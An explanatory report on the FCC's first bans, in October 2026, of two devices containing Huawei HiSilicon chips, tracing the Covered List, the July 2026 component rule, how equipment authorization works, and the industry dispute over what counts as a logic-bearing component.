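# The FCC's First Bans on Devices Containing Huawei Chips

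## What did the FCC ban in October 2026, and how does it control which devices are sold?

On 22 October 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) banned two products from the US market because they contained chips from HiSilicon, a subsidiary of the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei. The products were a dashboard camera and a wireless video transmitter, which sends a camera's picture to a screen or recorder without a cable. The FCC regulates radio, telecommunications and devices that emit radio energy in the United States.

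The FCC had refused to approve Huawei's own new telecommunications and video surveillance equipment since 2022. In October, it objected to a single component. The component rule, in effect since 13 October, bars approval of a device if a company on a government security list made certain parts inside it, broadly those that process data. These two products were the first to fall under the rule, which works through an approval system that the FCC built to stop electronics from disturbing radio signals.

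### The action and the reactions to it

The FCC announced the decision in a press release titled "FCC Blocks Two Devices Containing Foreign Surveillance Chips". As Smalley (2026) reports in *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei*, the FCC explained the decision by noting that HiSilicon advertises its products as "designed for the surveillance market" and as having built-in "detection algorithms for human faces". Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, said that video devices with surveillance chips from listed companies "pose an obvious and unacceptable risk to the nation and our people". According to Smalley, Carr also called the products potential spyware.

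The FCC established that each of the two devices contains a HiSilicon chip, and it quoted how HiSilicon sells such chips. Carr's warning is about a class of suppliers rather than these devices in particular. No account of the release mentions a test of either device, a flaw in its software or a recording obtained by an unauthorized person. The component rule doesn't require such evidence, because the identity of the chip's maker is enough.

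Some of the coverage made the chips sound more capable than the FCC did. Lai Jiaqi (2026), in *US Uses New Rule for the First Time, Blocking Devices with HiSilicon Chips*, an article for the Chinese news site Guancha, changed the FCC's "detection algorithms" to face recognition algorithms. The Russian state agency Sputnik made the same change in *US Bans Third-Party Devices with Blacklisted Companies' Chips for the First Time* (2026). Detection finds a face in a picture, while recognition identifies whose face it is. The marketing line the FCC quoted covers only detection.

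The public does not know which two products these were. TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* describes both as unnamed, and no other press coverage or legal commentary on the action gives a maker, model or approval number. Outsiders therefore cannot look up what the devices do with their pictures, whether they connect to the internet, or whether the same models were already on sale elsewhere.

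The exact legal step is unclear too. *Covered List Roundup*, an alert that the law firm Wiley published on 27 October, attributes the action to the FCC's Office of Engineering and Technology (OET), which runs the approval system, and states that OET "precluded" the two products from being marketed or sold. This could equally mean that OET refused a pending application or cancelled an approval only a few days old. It is less likely that OET halted sales of a product with a long-standing approval, because the action came only nine days after the component rule took effect. Under the procedure that the FCC (2026) described in a June notice, halting imports and marketing of listed equipment with an earlier approval starts with a public notice and at least 30 days for comments.

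Huawei did not immediately answer Smalley's request for comment. Nobody has named the makers of the two devices, and they have not commented publicly.

The Chinese government does not appear to have commented specifically on the two devices. Sputnik's *US Bans Two Devices Containing Chinese-Made "Surveillance Chips"* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, instead cites the foreign ministry's standing position that China opposes stretching the concept of national security to suppress Chinese companies and will take the measures it considers necessary to protect them.

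China responded more sharply a week later, to a different decision. On 29 October the FCC voted to stop accepting device testing or certification done in China and other "non-reciprocal economies" from 1 December 2028. China's commerce ministry replied the next day, and the state news agency Xinhua published its reply as *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions on the FCC's Test Laboratory Restrictions* (2026). The spokesperson complained that the FCC had for some time been issuing repeated restrictions despite China's protests and an understanding between the two countries' leaders. The spokesperson also said that China had already taken countermeasures and would take more if Washington persisted, but remained open to talks. *China slams US restrictions on Chinese telecom carriers, testing labs* (2026), in China Daily, reports a similar protest from the foreign ministry on the same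 day. These protests belong to a wider dispute in which HiSilicon's chips are at most one issue.

The component rule itself drew criticism when the FCC adopted it in July. Ma (2026), in *FCC votes to bar devices with components from Chinese firms*, an article in the state-run Global Times, cited Chinese experts who called the rule a protectionist escalation based more on politics than on evidence about security. These experts are hardly neutral, but their complaint about evidence has some basis in the October action, in which the FCC relied on who had made the chip and how that company advertised it.

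### Why a camera needs the FCC's approval

Any circuit that switches current on and off very quickly gives off some radio energy. Too much of it can drown out a phone call or a broadcast, so the FCC sets limits and requires evidence that a product meets them before it is sold. This approval is called equipment authorization. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Bans the Import and Sale of Chinese Equipment* (2022) says the programme is meant to ensure that phones, "smart" watches and other wireless devices meet technical standards on harmful interference. According to Wiley's lawyers, virtually all products that emit radio-frequency energy need authorization, whether they emit it intentionally or not.

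A wireless video transmitter emits radio energy on purpose, and so does a dashboard camera with Wi-Fi when it sends a clip to the driver's phone. A dashboard camera without any radio would still need authorization, because its processor emits a little radio energy as a by-product.

There are two routes to authorization. Certification is the stricter one and applies to most products that transmit on purpose. First, a test laboratory recognised by the FCC measures the device's emissions. The applicant, usually the manufacturer or a company acting for it, then sends the test report, photographs and a technical description of the device to a certification body (formally, a Telecommunication Certification Body), a private organisation that reviews applications on the FCC's behalf. If the papers are in order, the certification body issues a grant and enters it in the FCC's database. OET supervises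 these bodies, tells them how to interpret the rules, and can intervene in individual cases.

A certified device carries an FCC ID, a short code that usually appears on its label or in its settings menu. The first characters identify the company that holds the approval and the rest identify the product. Anyone can look up the code in the FCC's public database and read the device's file, which often includes test reports and photographs of the circuit boards. With an FCC ID, readers could examine the products in the October action themselves, but the coverage doesn't give one.

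The lighter route is the Supplier's Declaration of Conformity (SDoC), used mainly for products that emit radio energy only as a by-product, such as computer monitors. The supplier arranges the tests, declares that the product meets the limits and keeps the records in case the FCC asks for them. It files no application and receives no FCC ID, and no outside body reviews its work, although a party in the United States must take responsibility for the declaration. Companies on the security list may not use this route. The FCC's November 2022 order requires them to use certification instead, according to *Import Authorizations Banned for Telecom Equipment Deemed Risky to National Security*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

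That order also turned an engineering check into a security check. According to the FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), the July order that contains the component rule, every applicant for certification has since then had to do the following:

- attest that the equipment is not on the security list;
- state whether the applicant is itself a listed company, or a subsidiary or affiliate of one;
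- name an agent in the United States who can receive legal papers.

The FCC can revoke an approval through a shortened procedure if the applicant's attestation about the equipment was false. These attestations are important because radio emissions tests cannot identify who made a chip. Lai notes that the FCC did not explain whether the applicants in October had disclosed the HiSilicon chips or whether officials had spotted them in the photographs.

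Refusing to authorize a device amounts to banning its sale. Without authorization, a device generally cannot be imported into, marketed in or sold in the United States, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices*. Under the FCC's rules, "marketing" includes advertising a device and offering it for sale. Some kinds of equipment are normally exempt from authorization, but the 2022 order ended these exemptions for equipment on the security list. The FCC can therefore keep a new camera off the market by withholding approval, without having to order shops to remove it.

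### The Covered List, and why HiSilicon counts

The security list is called the Covered List. It is a public list of equipment and services that pose an unacceptable risk to US national security or to the safety of people in the United States. The FCC publishes it, under the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019, but does not decide by itself what goes on it. The Act allows an entry only when one of four sources has made a specific determination:

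- an interagency body of the executive branch with expertise in national security;
- the Department of Commerce, acting under a 2019 executive order on the technology supply chain;
- a national security agency, such as the Department of Homeland Security or the FBI;
- Congress, through a provision of a 2018 defence law that names Huawei and four other Chinese companies.

An addition from the summer of 2026 illustrates the sequence. On 27 July, according to a notice from the FCC (2026), an interagency body convened by the White House sent the FCC two determinations, one on power inverters and one on advanced robotic devices. The FCC's Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau then published the entries, and a fact sheet from the FCC (2026) dates the update to 28 July. The FCC can hardly have made its own risk assessment in one day, and the Act does not require it to make one.

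Those two entries cover whole categories of foreign-produced goods, whichever company makes them. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* describes this as a recent change, since the FCC had traditionally listed specific companies. The FCC did this first with drones in December 2025, then with consumer routers in March 2026. The component rule applies only to the older kind of entry, which identifies a company.

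Huawei has had such an entry since 12 March 2021, but its chipmaking subsidiary, HiSilicon, has none of its own. Lai notes that HiSilicon's name is absent from the list, whereas Smalley writes that HiSilicon "was included" on it. Both are defensible, because the FCC's 2022 order established that a company's entry also covers equipment from its subsidiaries and affiliates. HiSilicon therefore has the same legal status as Huawei, and the term "listed company" covers both.

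HiSilicon is an easy case because Huawei is well known to own it, but other suppliers will be harder to check. Wiley's lawyers warn that there is no central list of all the companies whose components trigger the prohibition, so a manufacturer that buys a chip from an obscure supplier has to trace the supplier's ownership itself.

The FCC treats all telecommunications and video surveillance equipment from the telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE as covered. It covers such equipment from the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the radio maker Hytera only for certain uses, including public safety and the surveillance of critical infrastructure. Under the component rule, OET treats a device as though the listed company had built all of it, so a video product with a HiSilicon chip gets the same stricter treatment as Huawei's and ZTE's own products.

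### What the action left alone

OET banned the dashboard camera and the video transmitter by applying Huawei's existing entry on the Covered List, together with the component rule. TechRadar wrongly reported that the two products had themselves been added to the list. No determination about either product preceded the ban, and OET has no power to make one. TechRadar also got the chipmaker's name wrong, calling it "HiVision".

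The Covered List applies to equipment that companies want to bring into the United States and sell there, while export controls govern what leaves the country. The best-known export control list, the Commerce Department's Entity List, restricts sales of American technology to the companies on it, which have included Huawei since 2019. Huawei is also on the Covered List, but the two lists have different legal bases, and a company can be on one without being on the other. Tom's Hardware's *FCC issues first bans under new chip-level rule* confuses them when it describes the parts as coming from manufacturers on "US export restriction lists".

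The FCC's action covered marketing and sale, and did not tell people who already owned a camera with a HiSilicon chip to stop using it. In October 2025, the FCC had taken the harsher step of creating a procedure to halt imports and marketing of listed equipment it had approved earlier, but it still let people keep using what they had. When it listed foreign-made robots and inverters in July 2026, models approved earlier could stay on sale, according to Squire Patton Boggs.

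Makers of such products can have difficulty changing them later. In the same week as the two bans, OET granted a waiver allowing hardware changes to a robotics product it had already approved. Wiley's lawyers say the waiver was the first of its kind. According to TechRadar, it went to Intel, which wanted it for foreign-made factory robots.

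## Why could other companies use Huawei chips until then?

The United States had restricted Huawei for years before the FCC rejected another company's product over a Huawei chip. The restrictions came in steps, each of which left a large part of the market open. Congress and the FCC first limited what public money could buy, then ended approvals for listed companies' own new products. The FCC did not address chips inside other companies' products until 2026.

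### Limits on public money, 2017 to 2021

Congress started with the government's own purchases. In December 2017 it barred the Defense Department from using telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. In August 2018 it extended the restrictions to the whole federal government through section 889 of the defence authorization act for 2019, which also names Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera. IPVM's *NDAA Video Surveillance Ban / Blacklists Guide* (2020), from a trade publication on video surveillance, divides section 889 into three prohibitions:

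- Since August 2019, federal agencies may not buy systems that use the named companies' equipment as a "substantial or essential component".
- Since August 2020, agencies may not sign contracts with a company that uses such equipment, even if the use has nothing to do with the contract.
- Since August 2020, nobody may spend federal grants or loans on it.

Federal purchasing law dealt with parts from the start. IPVM concluded that the purchasing ban applied to any camera built around a HiSilicon chip. On that reading, an installer could not put one in an Air Force barracks, and a security firm that used a few such cameras itself could not win a contract at a Navy base, even for wire fencing. The camera seller SCW read the law as banning HiSilicon chips in telecommunications but not in surveillance. The wording leaves room for dispute because section 889 covers "telecommunications equipment"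 from Huawei and ZTE but "video surveillance and telecommunications equipment" from the other three companies it names. On either reading, shops and homeowners could still buy the cameras with private money.

The FCC took the same approach to subsidies in November 2019, when it barred the use of its universal service fund, which subsidises phone and internet service, to buy equipment from companies that threaten national security. It finalised its designation of Huawei and ZTE as such companies in June 2020. The Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act, passed in March 2020, created the Covered List and a programme to reimburse network operators for replacing risky equipment. Operators in the programme had to destroy the Huawei and ZTE equipment they removed. The FCC later cited this requirement as a sign that Congress considered even components of such equipment dangerous.

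The first Covered List, published in March 2021, contained equipment from the five companies in section 889, but it didn't stop the FCC from approving their new products. Jessica Rosenworcel, then the FCC's chairwoman, acknowledged that the agency had "continued to put its stamp of approval" on listed equipment, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Companies could import the equipment and sell it to anyone who wasn't using federal funds. IPVM told the FCC that Hikvision and Dahua had filed many applications after the list came out.

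### The 2022 ban on finished products

In June 2021 the FCC proposed to stop approving equipment on the Covered List. Applicants would also have had to attest that no component of their device was covered equipment, and the FCC asked whether they should submit a parts list naming each component's maker.

Congress passed the Secure Equipment Act before the FCC had decided. The law, signed on 11 November 2021, gave the agency one year to adopt rules in the same proceeding and to clarify that it would no longer review or approve applications for listed equipment.

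The FCC adopted its order exactly a year later, on 11 November 2022, and released it two weeks after that. Certification bodies had to stop granting approvals to all five companies immediately, and the full rules took effect on 6 February 2023, according to the FCC (2023). For Huawei and ZTE, the order ended new approvals of all telecommunications and video surveillance equipment. Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera could in principle win approvals again, but only after the FCC accepted each company's plan to keep its products out of prohibited uses, such as guarding government buildings.

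The order left parts for later. Industry had raised several objections to including them:

- The Consumer Technology Association, which represents electronics companies, warned that makers of light switches or power tools would face extra paperwork over a harmless component.
- NTCA, which represents rural broadband providers, argued that small network operators cannot find out who made every component in their equipment.
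- NCTA, the cable industry's association, pointed out that the 2020 Act does not mention components at all.
- The camera maker i-PRO asked the FCC to confirm that computer chips are not "equipment" under its rules and need no authorization.

Huawei argued more broadly that removing a few companies' products would barely reduce the overall risk, because almost every supplier's products contain some Chinese parts. This is a reasonable objection to a rule aimed at five companies, but it can also support a much wider ban, which some security analysts later requested.

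The FCC postponed the decision, but it wrote that certain components from listed companies could pose a risk similar to that of the companies' finished products, and it asked the public which ones. In its questions, it already distinguished simple parts such as resistors and diodes from processors and flash memory, which can handle data or hold instructions.

### The gap this left

One example of the gap is a four-megapixel camera sold by Uniview, a Chinese camera maker. IPVM's *How To See If Your Camera Uses Huawei Hisilicon Chips* identifies its main chip as a version of the HiSilicon Hi3516C released in 2016. IPVM describes Uniview as effectively a spin-out of a Huawei business, but Uniview was not one of the five companies on the first Covered List.

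If Uniview had applied in 2024 for approval of a new camera that used the same chip to process its pictures, it could have truthfully attested that the camera was not covered equipment, because the attestation did not extend to individual parts. The FCC would have refused a Huawei camera that used the chip the same way, because the agency looked only at who had produced the camera.

The 2022 order also covered "white label" products, which one company makes and another sells under its own name, so Huawei could not exploit this gap by changing the label. The gap existed only where an unlisted company had produced the camera itself and bought the chip as a part. Lerman Senter's *FCC Changes Equipment Authorization Rules*, a law firm's summary, notes that before July 2026 no mechanism existed to stop other companies from using listed companies' components.

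During the earlier campaign against Huawei's network equipment, BloombergQuint's *Huawei Is Blocked in U.S., But Its Chips Power Cameras Everywhere* reported that about 60 percent of surveillance cameras contained HiSilicon chips, including some in American pizzerias, offices and banks.

### Radio modules first, in October 2025

Most groups that answered the FCC's questions about parts opposed a ban or wanted a narrow one. Several asked the agency to wait for a government task force that was developing a standard hardware bill of materials, a list of a product's physical parts. Security-minded commenters wanted faster action. The consultancy Horizon Advisory warned that Chinese modules were reaching American buyers inside products with trusted brand names.

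On 28 October 2025 the FCC banned only one kind of part, the modular transmitter. This is a self-contained radio unit, such as a Wi-Fi or cellular module, that needs only power and an input signal to work. Once a module's maker has had it certified, other companies can build it into laptops, cameras or meters, often without a new approval for the radio. The FCC (2025) called this the "modular transmitter loophole" because a listed company's module could enter the market inside another company's lawful product.

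The new rule bars approval of any modular transmitter that is covered equipment, and of any device that contains one. It applies even if the FCC approved the module earlier. It also applies to a transmitter that never had its own approval but could have qualified for one.

The rule did not cover HiSilicon video processors because of how the FCC justified it. A modular transmitter can receive its own authorization, so the FCC could treat it as communications equipment in its own right, which was already covered if Huawei made it. Approving a camera with that module inside would then amount to approving the module. This reasoning does not work for a chip that only processes video, because it is not a transmitter and cannot be authorized as one. A dashboard camera with a HiSilicon processor could therefore still get approval if another company made its Wi-Fi module, but not if Huawei did.

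The same order broadly defined "produced by", the phrase that connects equipment to a listed company. A device generally counts as produced by Huawei if Huawei designed, manufactured, assembled or developed it, and more than one company can produce the same device. The FCC applied the phrase to the device as a whole and did not extend it to whoever designed a camera's main chip, though one could argue that the chip's designer helped to produce the camera. In the same document, the FCC asked whether it should ban devices with listed companies' semiconductors, a question that would have made little sense if they were already banned.

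Modules from Chinese companies that were not on the FCC's list also stayed legal. In September 2023 the FCC wrote to security agencies about Quectel and Fibocom, two makers of cellular modules, but it cannot add a company to the list on its own authority.

### A separate change: whole classes of foreign-made products

From December 2025 the FCC also added entries to the Covered List that apply regardless of who made a product's chips. They cover all drones and their critical components, consumer routers, power inverters and advanced mobile robots that are "foreign-produced". Morrison Foerster explains that a product designed in the United States but assembled abroad counts as foreign-produced. A router assembled in Vietnam would therefore be covered even if all its chips were American. To avoid this, a product must generally be made in the United States, with domestic parts accounting for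 more than 65 percent of the cost of its components. In January 2026 the government temporarily exempted drones that the Pentagon had cleared and those that met the domestic-content standard, and it later removed toy drones from the list. Makers of other products can seek a "conditional approval" from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) or the Department of Homeland Security, usually by committing to manufacture in the United States. Routers from Netgear, Adtran, Amazon and eero received one in April 2026. The FCC's October 2025 order also prohibited changes, even software security updates, to approved products that had since become covered. OET waived that prohibition for drones and routers, and the waivers now run until 2029. Since May 2026 it has also granted one-year waivers for some hardware changes to home routers, which the FCC says are needed because of parts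 shortages.

### From a question to the July 2026 vote

The component rule grew out of questions the FCC published with its October 2025 order. The FCC asked whether to refuse devices that contain "logic-bearing hardware, firmware, or software" from listed companies. The phrase came from Team Telecom, a committee of government agencies that reviews foreign involvement in US telecommunications. In a 2023 filing for a different FCC proceeding, Team Telecom had used it to describe how foreign adversaries could gain influence over American networks.

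The FCC asked whether "logic-bearing hardware" included semiconductors or whether it should name them separately. It also asked how manufacturers could identify the affected parts, what substitutes would cost and how much time companies would need. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, had earlier asked for at least two years to find replacement parts. It now objected that the phrase was too vague for companies to tell which devices the ban would affect.

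Other commenters wanted the FCC to go further. David Feith and Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, had proposed banning devices with semiconductors, radio modules or certain other components from any company under a foreign adversary's control or jurisdiction. The ban would have covered Chinese suppliers that no security agency had singled out.

On 1 July 2026 the FCC published a draft order to close what it called the "component part loophole". The commission adopted it on 22 July, with Carr and Commissioners Gomez and Trusty all in favour. In its announcement, the FCC (2026) said that if it would refuse a device made by a listed company, it should also refuse a device with a "smart" component from that company.

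The previous October, the FCC had based its modular transmitter rule on the part itself being covered equipment. In July it instead found that a processor from a listed company makes the whole device about as risky as one built by that company, whether or not the processor could ever be authorized on its own. This finding allowed the FCC to extend its rules to HiSilicon's camera chips, more than five years after it had first proposed to deal with parts.

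The FCC did not adopt the wider ban on components from companies under a foreign adversary's control, citing a lack of support in the record, but it reserved the right to revisit it. It also left software from listed companies for a further round of comments. CTIA had requested two years for manufacturers, but the component rule took effect on 13 October, less than three months after the vote.

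## What exactly does the component rule forbid?

Under the component rule, the FCC refuses to authorize a device that contains a logic-bearing hardware component (roughly, a part that handles data) from a listed company, if it would have to refuse the same device had that company produced all of it. Both conditions appear in the July order, formally titled *Third Report and Order and Third Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026).

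Under the second condition, an applicant must check whether the Covered List would block its device if the chip's maker had produced the whole device. Suppose a company in Ohio builds a video doorbell around a Huawei chip. If Huawei's entry on the list would block the same doorbell as a Huawei product, the FCC refuses the Ohio company's doorbell too. Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* notes that it makes no difference who produces the finished device or where.

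The ban's scope therefore depends on the wording of each company's entry. A kitchen scale with a Huawei chip and no network connection should still get approval, since Huawei's entry covers only telecommunications and video surveillance equipment. Some entries cover only services, such as the phone and data services of China Telecom's American subsidiary. In a worked example, the FCC explains that an entry for a service doesn't affect equipment authorization, so it can't trigger the component rule.

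The rule applies only to companies identified on the list, so other manufacturers can still use chips from a company whose routers are listed only as foreign-made. It does apply to the Chinese drone makers DJI and Autel, because in December 2025 the FCC listed communications and video surveillance equipment from the companies named in a 2024 defence law, which include both.

A single part is enough to trigger the component rule. Unlike the purchasing ban in section 889, the rule doesn't require the part to be "substantial or essential". A HiSilicon chip that only runs a camera's status display counts as much as one that processes the pictures. The chip also counts if the camera maker bought it on another supplier's circuit board, because the finished camera still contains it.

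### Which parts count

The FCC defines a logic-bearing hardware component as any physical part that fits at least one of two descriptions:

- It generates and uses timing pulses at a rate above 9,000 per second, and it uses digital techniques.
- It generates and uses radio-frequency energy to process data, for example to compute, sort, store, retrieve or transfer it.

Timing pulses are the regular signals that keep the steps of a digital circuit in order. A rate of 9,000 pulses a second, or 9 kilohertz, is very slow for modern electronics. The crystal in an ordinary quartz watch vibrates 32,768 times a second, and a camera's main processor runs on hundreds of millions of pulses a second or more. The FCC chose 9 kilohertz because it is the lowest frequency at which the agency regulates interference, not because it found that slower chips are safer.

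Almost every chip meets the speed threshold, so whether the rule covers a component depends mostly on the phrase "digital techniques." A digital circuit represents information as separate values, usually ones and zeros, and applies logical rules to them. The FCC did not define the phrase, but it gave examples of fast circuits without logic. The electronics that drive a fluorescent lamp can switch current more than 9,000 times a second, but they fall outside the rule because they make no computations. The vibrating elements in ultrasonic cleaners fall outside it too.

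Most of the wording comes from section 15.3(k) of the FCC's rules, which defines "digital device" to limit stray radio emissions. That older definition covers an "unintentional radiator (device or system)", meaning a product that emits radio energy only as a by-product. For the component rule, the FCC dropped the restriction to unintentional radiators, so Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and cellular modules count too. It also replaced "device or system" with a longer list that includes modules, sub-assemblies and integrated circuits.

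The new definition includes radio transmitters, and it also applies to each part separately rather than to the whole product. The second change matters because the definition now covers nearly every digital chip on a circuit board, whereas under the old wording it was enough to know that a product contained digital circuits somewhere. Even a simple temperature sensor would probably count if it reports its readings over a clocked data line. The FCC, however, regards the inclusion of radio transmitters as the only substantial difference between the definitions, and Lerman Senter also describes them as essentially the same.

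The FCC illustrated the boundary with parts that manufacturers often use side by side:

| Function | Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | Processors and other digital chips | Resistors, capacitors, inductors, wiring and connectors |
| Power | Battery management system | Plain battery cell |
| Movement | Motor controller | Bare motor without a digital controller |

Encryption chips and the small controllers that supervise a server's other hardware also count, but housings, brackets and screws do not. The FCC hedged on some of its examples, writing only that a motor controller would "likely" qualify. It left such questions to OET, which can issue clarifications.

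According to the law firm Pillsbury, the rule excludes parts that are fixed, do not use digital techniques and cannot be programmed. Some digital chips meet only the first and third criteria, because they perform a single function that nobody can reprogram. The rule's definition does not require a part to be programmable, so it presumably covers these chips.

### Five devices under the rule

#### A dashboard camera with a HiSilicon chip

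A dashboard camera from an unlisted company might use a HiSilicon chip to process its pictures. The chip has a fast clock and digital logic, so it is a logic-bearing hardware component. Other firms manufacture HiSilicon's chips, but HiSilicon designs them, and design generally counts as production under the definition the FCC adopted in October 2025. The chip therefore comes from a listed company.

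If Huawei had built the camera itself, the FCC's decision whether to refuse it would depend on whether a dashboard camera counts as telecommunications or video surveillance equipment. Carr called the two products "video devices", according to Smalley, but that isn't a category on the Covered List. No account of the October release explains how OET classified them.

A dashboard camera could reasonably be called video surveillance equipment. It records passers-by and other people's cars, and many models also monitor their surroundings while the car is parked, much like a security camera. Tom's Hardware describes one HiSilicon chip as meant for both dashcams and wireless CCTV. But most drivers want to record a possible crash rather than watch people, and selling a chip for CCTV does not make every device that contains it surveillance equipment.

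OET may not have had to decide whether these devices are surveillance equipment. A camera that sends clips over Wi-Fi is arguably telecommunications equipment, and a wireless video transmitter fits that category better than it fits surveillance. The question would matter more for a dashboard camera that has no radio and only writes to a memory card. If that camera is not surveillance equipment, Huawei's entry would probably not cover it.

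#### A security camera with a Hikvision processor

Suppose an unlisted company makes a security camera with a processor from Hikvision. The rule covers processors, and Hikvision is listed, but its entry is limited to certain uses, such as public safety and the surveillance of critical infrastructure.

A certification body can't tell from a sample whether a camera will be used in a bakery or a power station. The FCC therefore applies the compliance plan requirement for Hikvision's own cameras to other companies' cameras that contain Hikvision processors. It won't authorize these cameras until the full commission approves Hikvision's plan, and then only for permitted uses.

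This makes the camera's manufacturer dependent on its supplier, because in the FCC's worked example it is the listed company's plan that needs approval. A maker of baby monitors apparently can't solve the problem by promising, on its own, to sell only to parents. Until a plan is approved, a Hikvision processor is as much of an obstacle as a HiSilicon one.

Such a plan's exclusions depend partly on the meaning of "critical infrastructure". In 2024 a federal appeals court threw out the FCC's original definition as too broad. According to Pillsbury, the FCC had failed to justify including systems merely "connected to" such infrastructure. In July the FCC switched to a definition from the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, which covers systems so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The FCC still counts systems used to provide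 vital functions in 16 sectors, so the list of prohibited sites remains long.

#### A dashboard camera with an unlisted Chinese company's chip

If the manufacturer of the dashboard camera replaces the HiSilicon chip with one from an unlisted Chinese company, the component rule does not forbid the new chip. It is still a logic-bearing hardware component and may detect faces just as well, but no listed company produced it. The manufacturer still has to check the supplier's ownership and make sure no other digital part of the camera comes from a listed company.

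The component rule could cover more chipmakers without being amended. The analyst Chris McGuire asked the FCC to list SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, three large Chinese chipmakers that Congress restricted in federal purchasing under section 5949 of the defence authorization act for 2023. The FCC replied that it can't add companies on its own initiative. But if one of the authorized security sources made a determination about communications equipment from these companies, the FCC would also refuse communications equipment containing their chips.

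#### A dashboard camera with a listed company's resistor

A resistor only limits the flow of current, so it is not a logic-bearing hardware component. If it is the only part from a listed company, the second condition has nothing to apply to and the camera passes. A listed company could also supply the camera's housing, screws and plain battery cell, but not the battery's management circuit.

#### A dashboard camera with a listed company's software

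Finally, the camera might contain no hardware from a listed company but run that company's software, such as LiteOS, a small operating system that Huawei developed for connected gadgets. The component rule doesn't prevent the camera's approval, since the definition covers only physical parts. This is odd, because an operating system can control the whole camera, and the rule forbids a listed company's chip even if it only runs the status display.

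The FCC said it left out software and firmware (the built-in software that controls a device's hardware) because too few commenters had supported a ban and because enforcement would be difficult. It did not find that software is safer.

The Covered List does, however, already have an entry for certain software, the cybersecurity and antivirus products of the Russian company Kaspersky. CAICT's *United States*, a notice from a Chinese government research institute, dates this entry to July 2024 and describes it as the only one for software at the time. It also reports that the certification bodies' council published guidance in February 2025 on how manufacturers and laboratories should check for listed software. The FCC could also refuse the camera under the older ban on finished products if a listed company did enough of the development work to count as a producer of the camera itself. The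 FCC considers all the circumstances when deciding who produced a device, so no fixed amount of programming would automatically make a company a producer.

### The dispute over breadth

Most of the industry groups that commented on components wanted a narrower rule or none, but some security analysts wanted one that would also have covered the last three cameras.

Other companies and associations agreed with CTIA that the term was too vague. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), which represents large technology companies, called categories such as "logic-bearing hardware" overbroad and unworkable. Garmin, a maker of navigation devices, asked for bright-line rules identifying the affected components. The FCC declined to list individual components, but it wrote the detailed definition and assigned OET to answer questions about it. This addresses much of the complaint about vagueness,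 because manufacturers have long worked with the definition of a digital device, but it doesn't narrow the category.

CTIA also proposed limiting the ban to components that can route or redirect users' data traffic or make that data visible. It took this wording from section 889 and the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act, and argued that many logic-bearing parts perform functions unrelated to user traffic.

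The FCC rejected the test on two grounds. First, data traffic isn't the only legal concern, because the Act also allows listings of equipment that poses an unacceptable risk in some other way. Second, a part can do damage without access to any data, for instance if hidden logic in an encryption chip lies dormant for years, or if a component creates power spikes that disrupt communications. The FCC cited AcidRain, malicious software that erased modems in Europe in 2022. That attack supports the point about disruption, though it did not depend on a chip supplier tampering with its product.

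Under CTIA's test, the October bans might have come out the same, because the main chip in a connected camera handles every picture and would probably have failed. But for smaller parts, officials would have had to study how each component worked inside each device, and a software update could have changed the result. The FCC's definition is easier to apply, though it also covers parts that could hardly harm anyone.

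ITI and INCOMPAS, an association of network and internet companies, objected that a ban on components would cover harmless parts with no radio function. The FCC answered that its definition includes only parts above the 9-kilohertz threshold. This mainly addresses the FCC's legal powers, because virtually every modern digital chip is above that threshold. The FCC also gave a more substantial answer, that the rule applies only to parts inside communications equipment that needs FCC authorization. This limits which kinds of finished product are affected, but not which kinds of chip within them.

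The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, wanted to bar devices with any component from a listed company, even a resistor. The FCC wrote that it agreed with the spirit of the proposal, but that parts with logic pose a higher risk because, unlike nails, paint and glue, they can carry out instructions, accept updates and respond to remote signals.

McGuire asked for a ban on listed companies' software and firmware as well as their hardware. The Hudson Institute's scholars made the broadest proposal on suppliers, asking the FCC to cover every one under a foreign adversary's control. The FCC rejected that proposal, acknowledging that commenters had described "enormous practical challenges". It then told industry that limiting the rule to listed companies weakened many of the legal and practical objections.

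That reassurance may not last, because the FCC opened a new round of comments on the subject in the same document that turned down FDD's request. According to Pillsbury, one open question is whether to refuse devices with any component from a listed company, including software and firmware. The summary that the FCC (2026) published in August also includes the option of a presumption against authorizing such devices, which would presumably let applicants argue for an exception. If the FCC adopts the full ban, the camera with the listed resistor and the one with the listed software will fail, while the one with the unlisted Chinese chip will still pass.

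### New applications only, from 13 October

The component rule applies to new authorizations. Companies may continue to import and sell devices that were already authorized, even if they contain a HiSilicon chip. But companies may not modify an approved device so that it becomes covered equipment, which should stop a manufacturer from getting approval with one chip and then switching to one from HiSilicon.

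The FCC also exempted applications that were pending when the rule took effect. According to Pillsbury, it did so after significant industry advocacy. The FCC reasoned that these applicants had prepared their applications under the old rules and might be unable to replace a component without starting again. It expected few such applications. An applicant loses the exemption by adding, replacing or changing a logic-bearing hardware component after the effective date, but not by changing a resistor.

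If OET stopped the two products at the application stage, their makers must therefore have applied between 13 and 22 October or changed a digital part in an older application during those days.

The FCC extended the exemption to applications under the Supplier's Declaration of Conformity, the lighter route to authorization, but suppliers on that route don't file applications. A company still testing a computer monitor on 13 October would therefore have had no pending application for the exemption to cover.

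Everyone else got no transition period beyond the wait for the rule to take effect. The FCC argued that a long transition would let manufacturers "flood the market with potentially compromised devices". It added that the listed companies had been known security risks for years, so careful manufacturers should already have addressed the risk.

Some companies had reason to expect an even earlier start, because Lerman Senter told its readers that the new rules would take effect on 8 September. That date seems to come from a confusion between two documents. The FCC had made its rules effective 30 days after their publication in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The text that the Register published on 7 August contained only the July decision's proposals for further rules. That entry is marked as a proposed rule and has no effective date. Its deadline for comments was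 8 September, as the FCC's *Order* (2026) of 26 August confirms.

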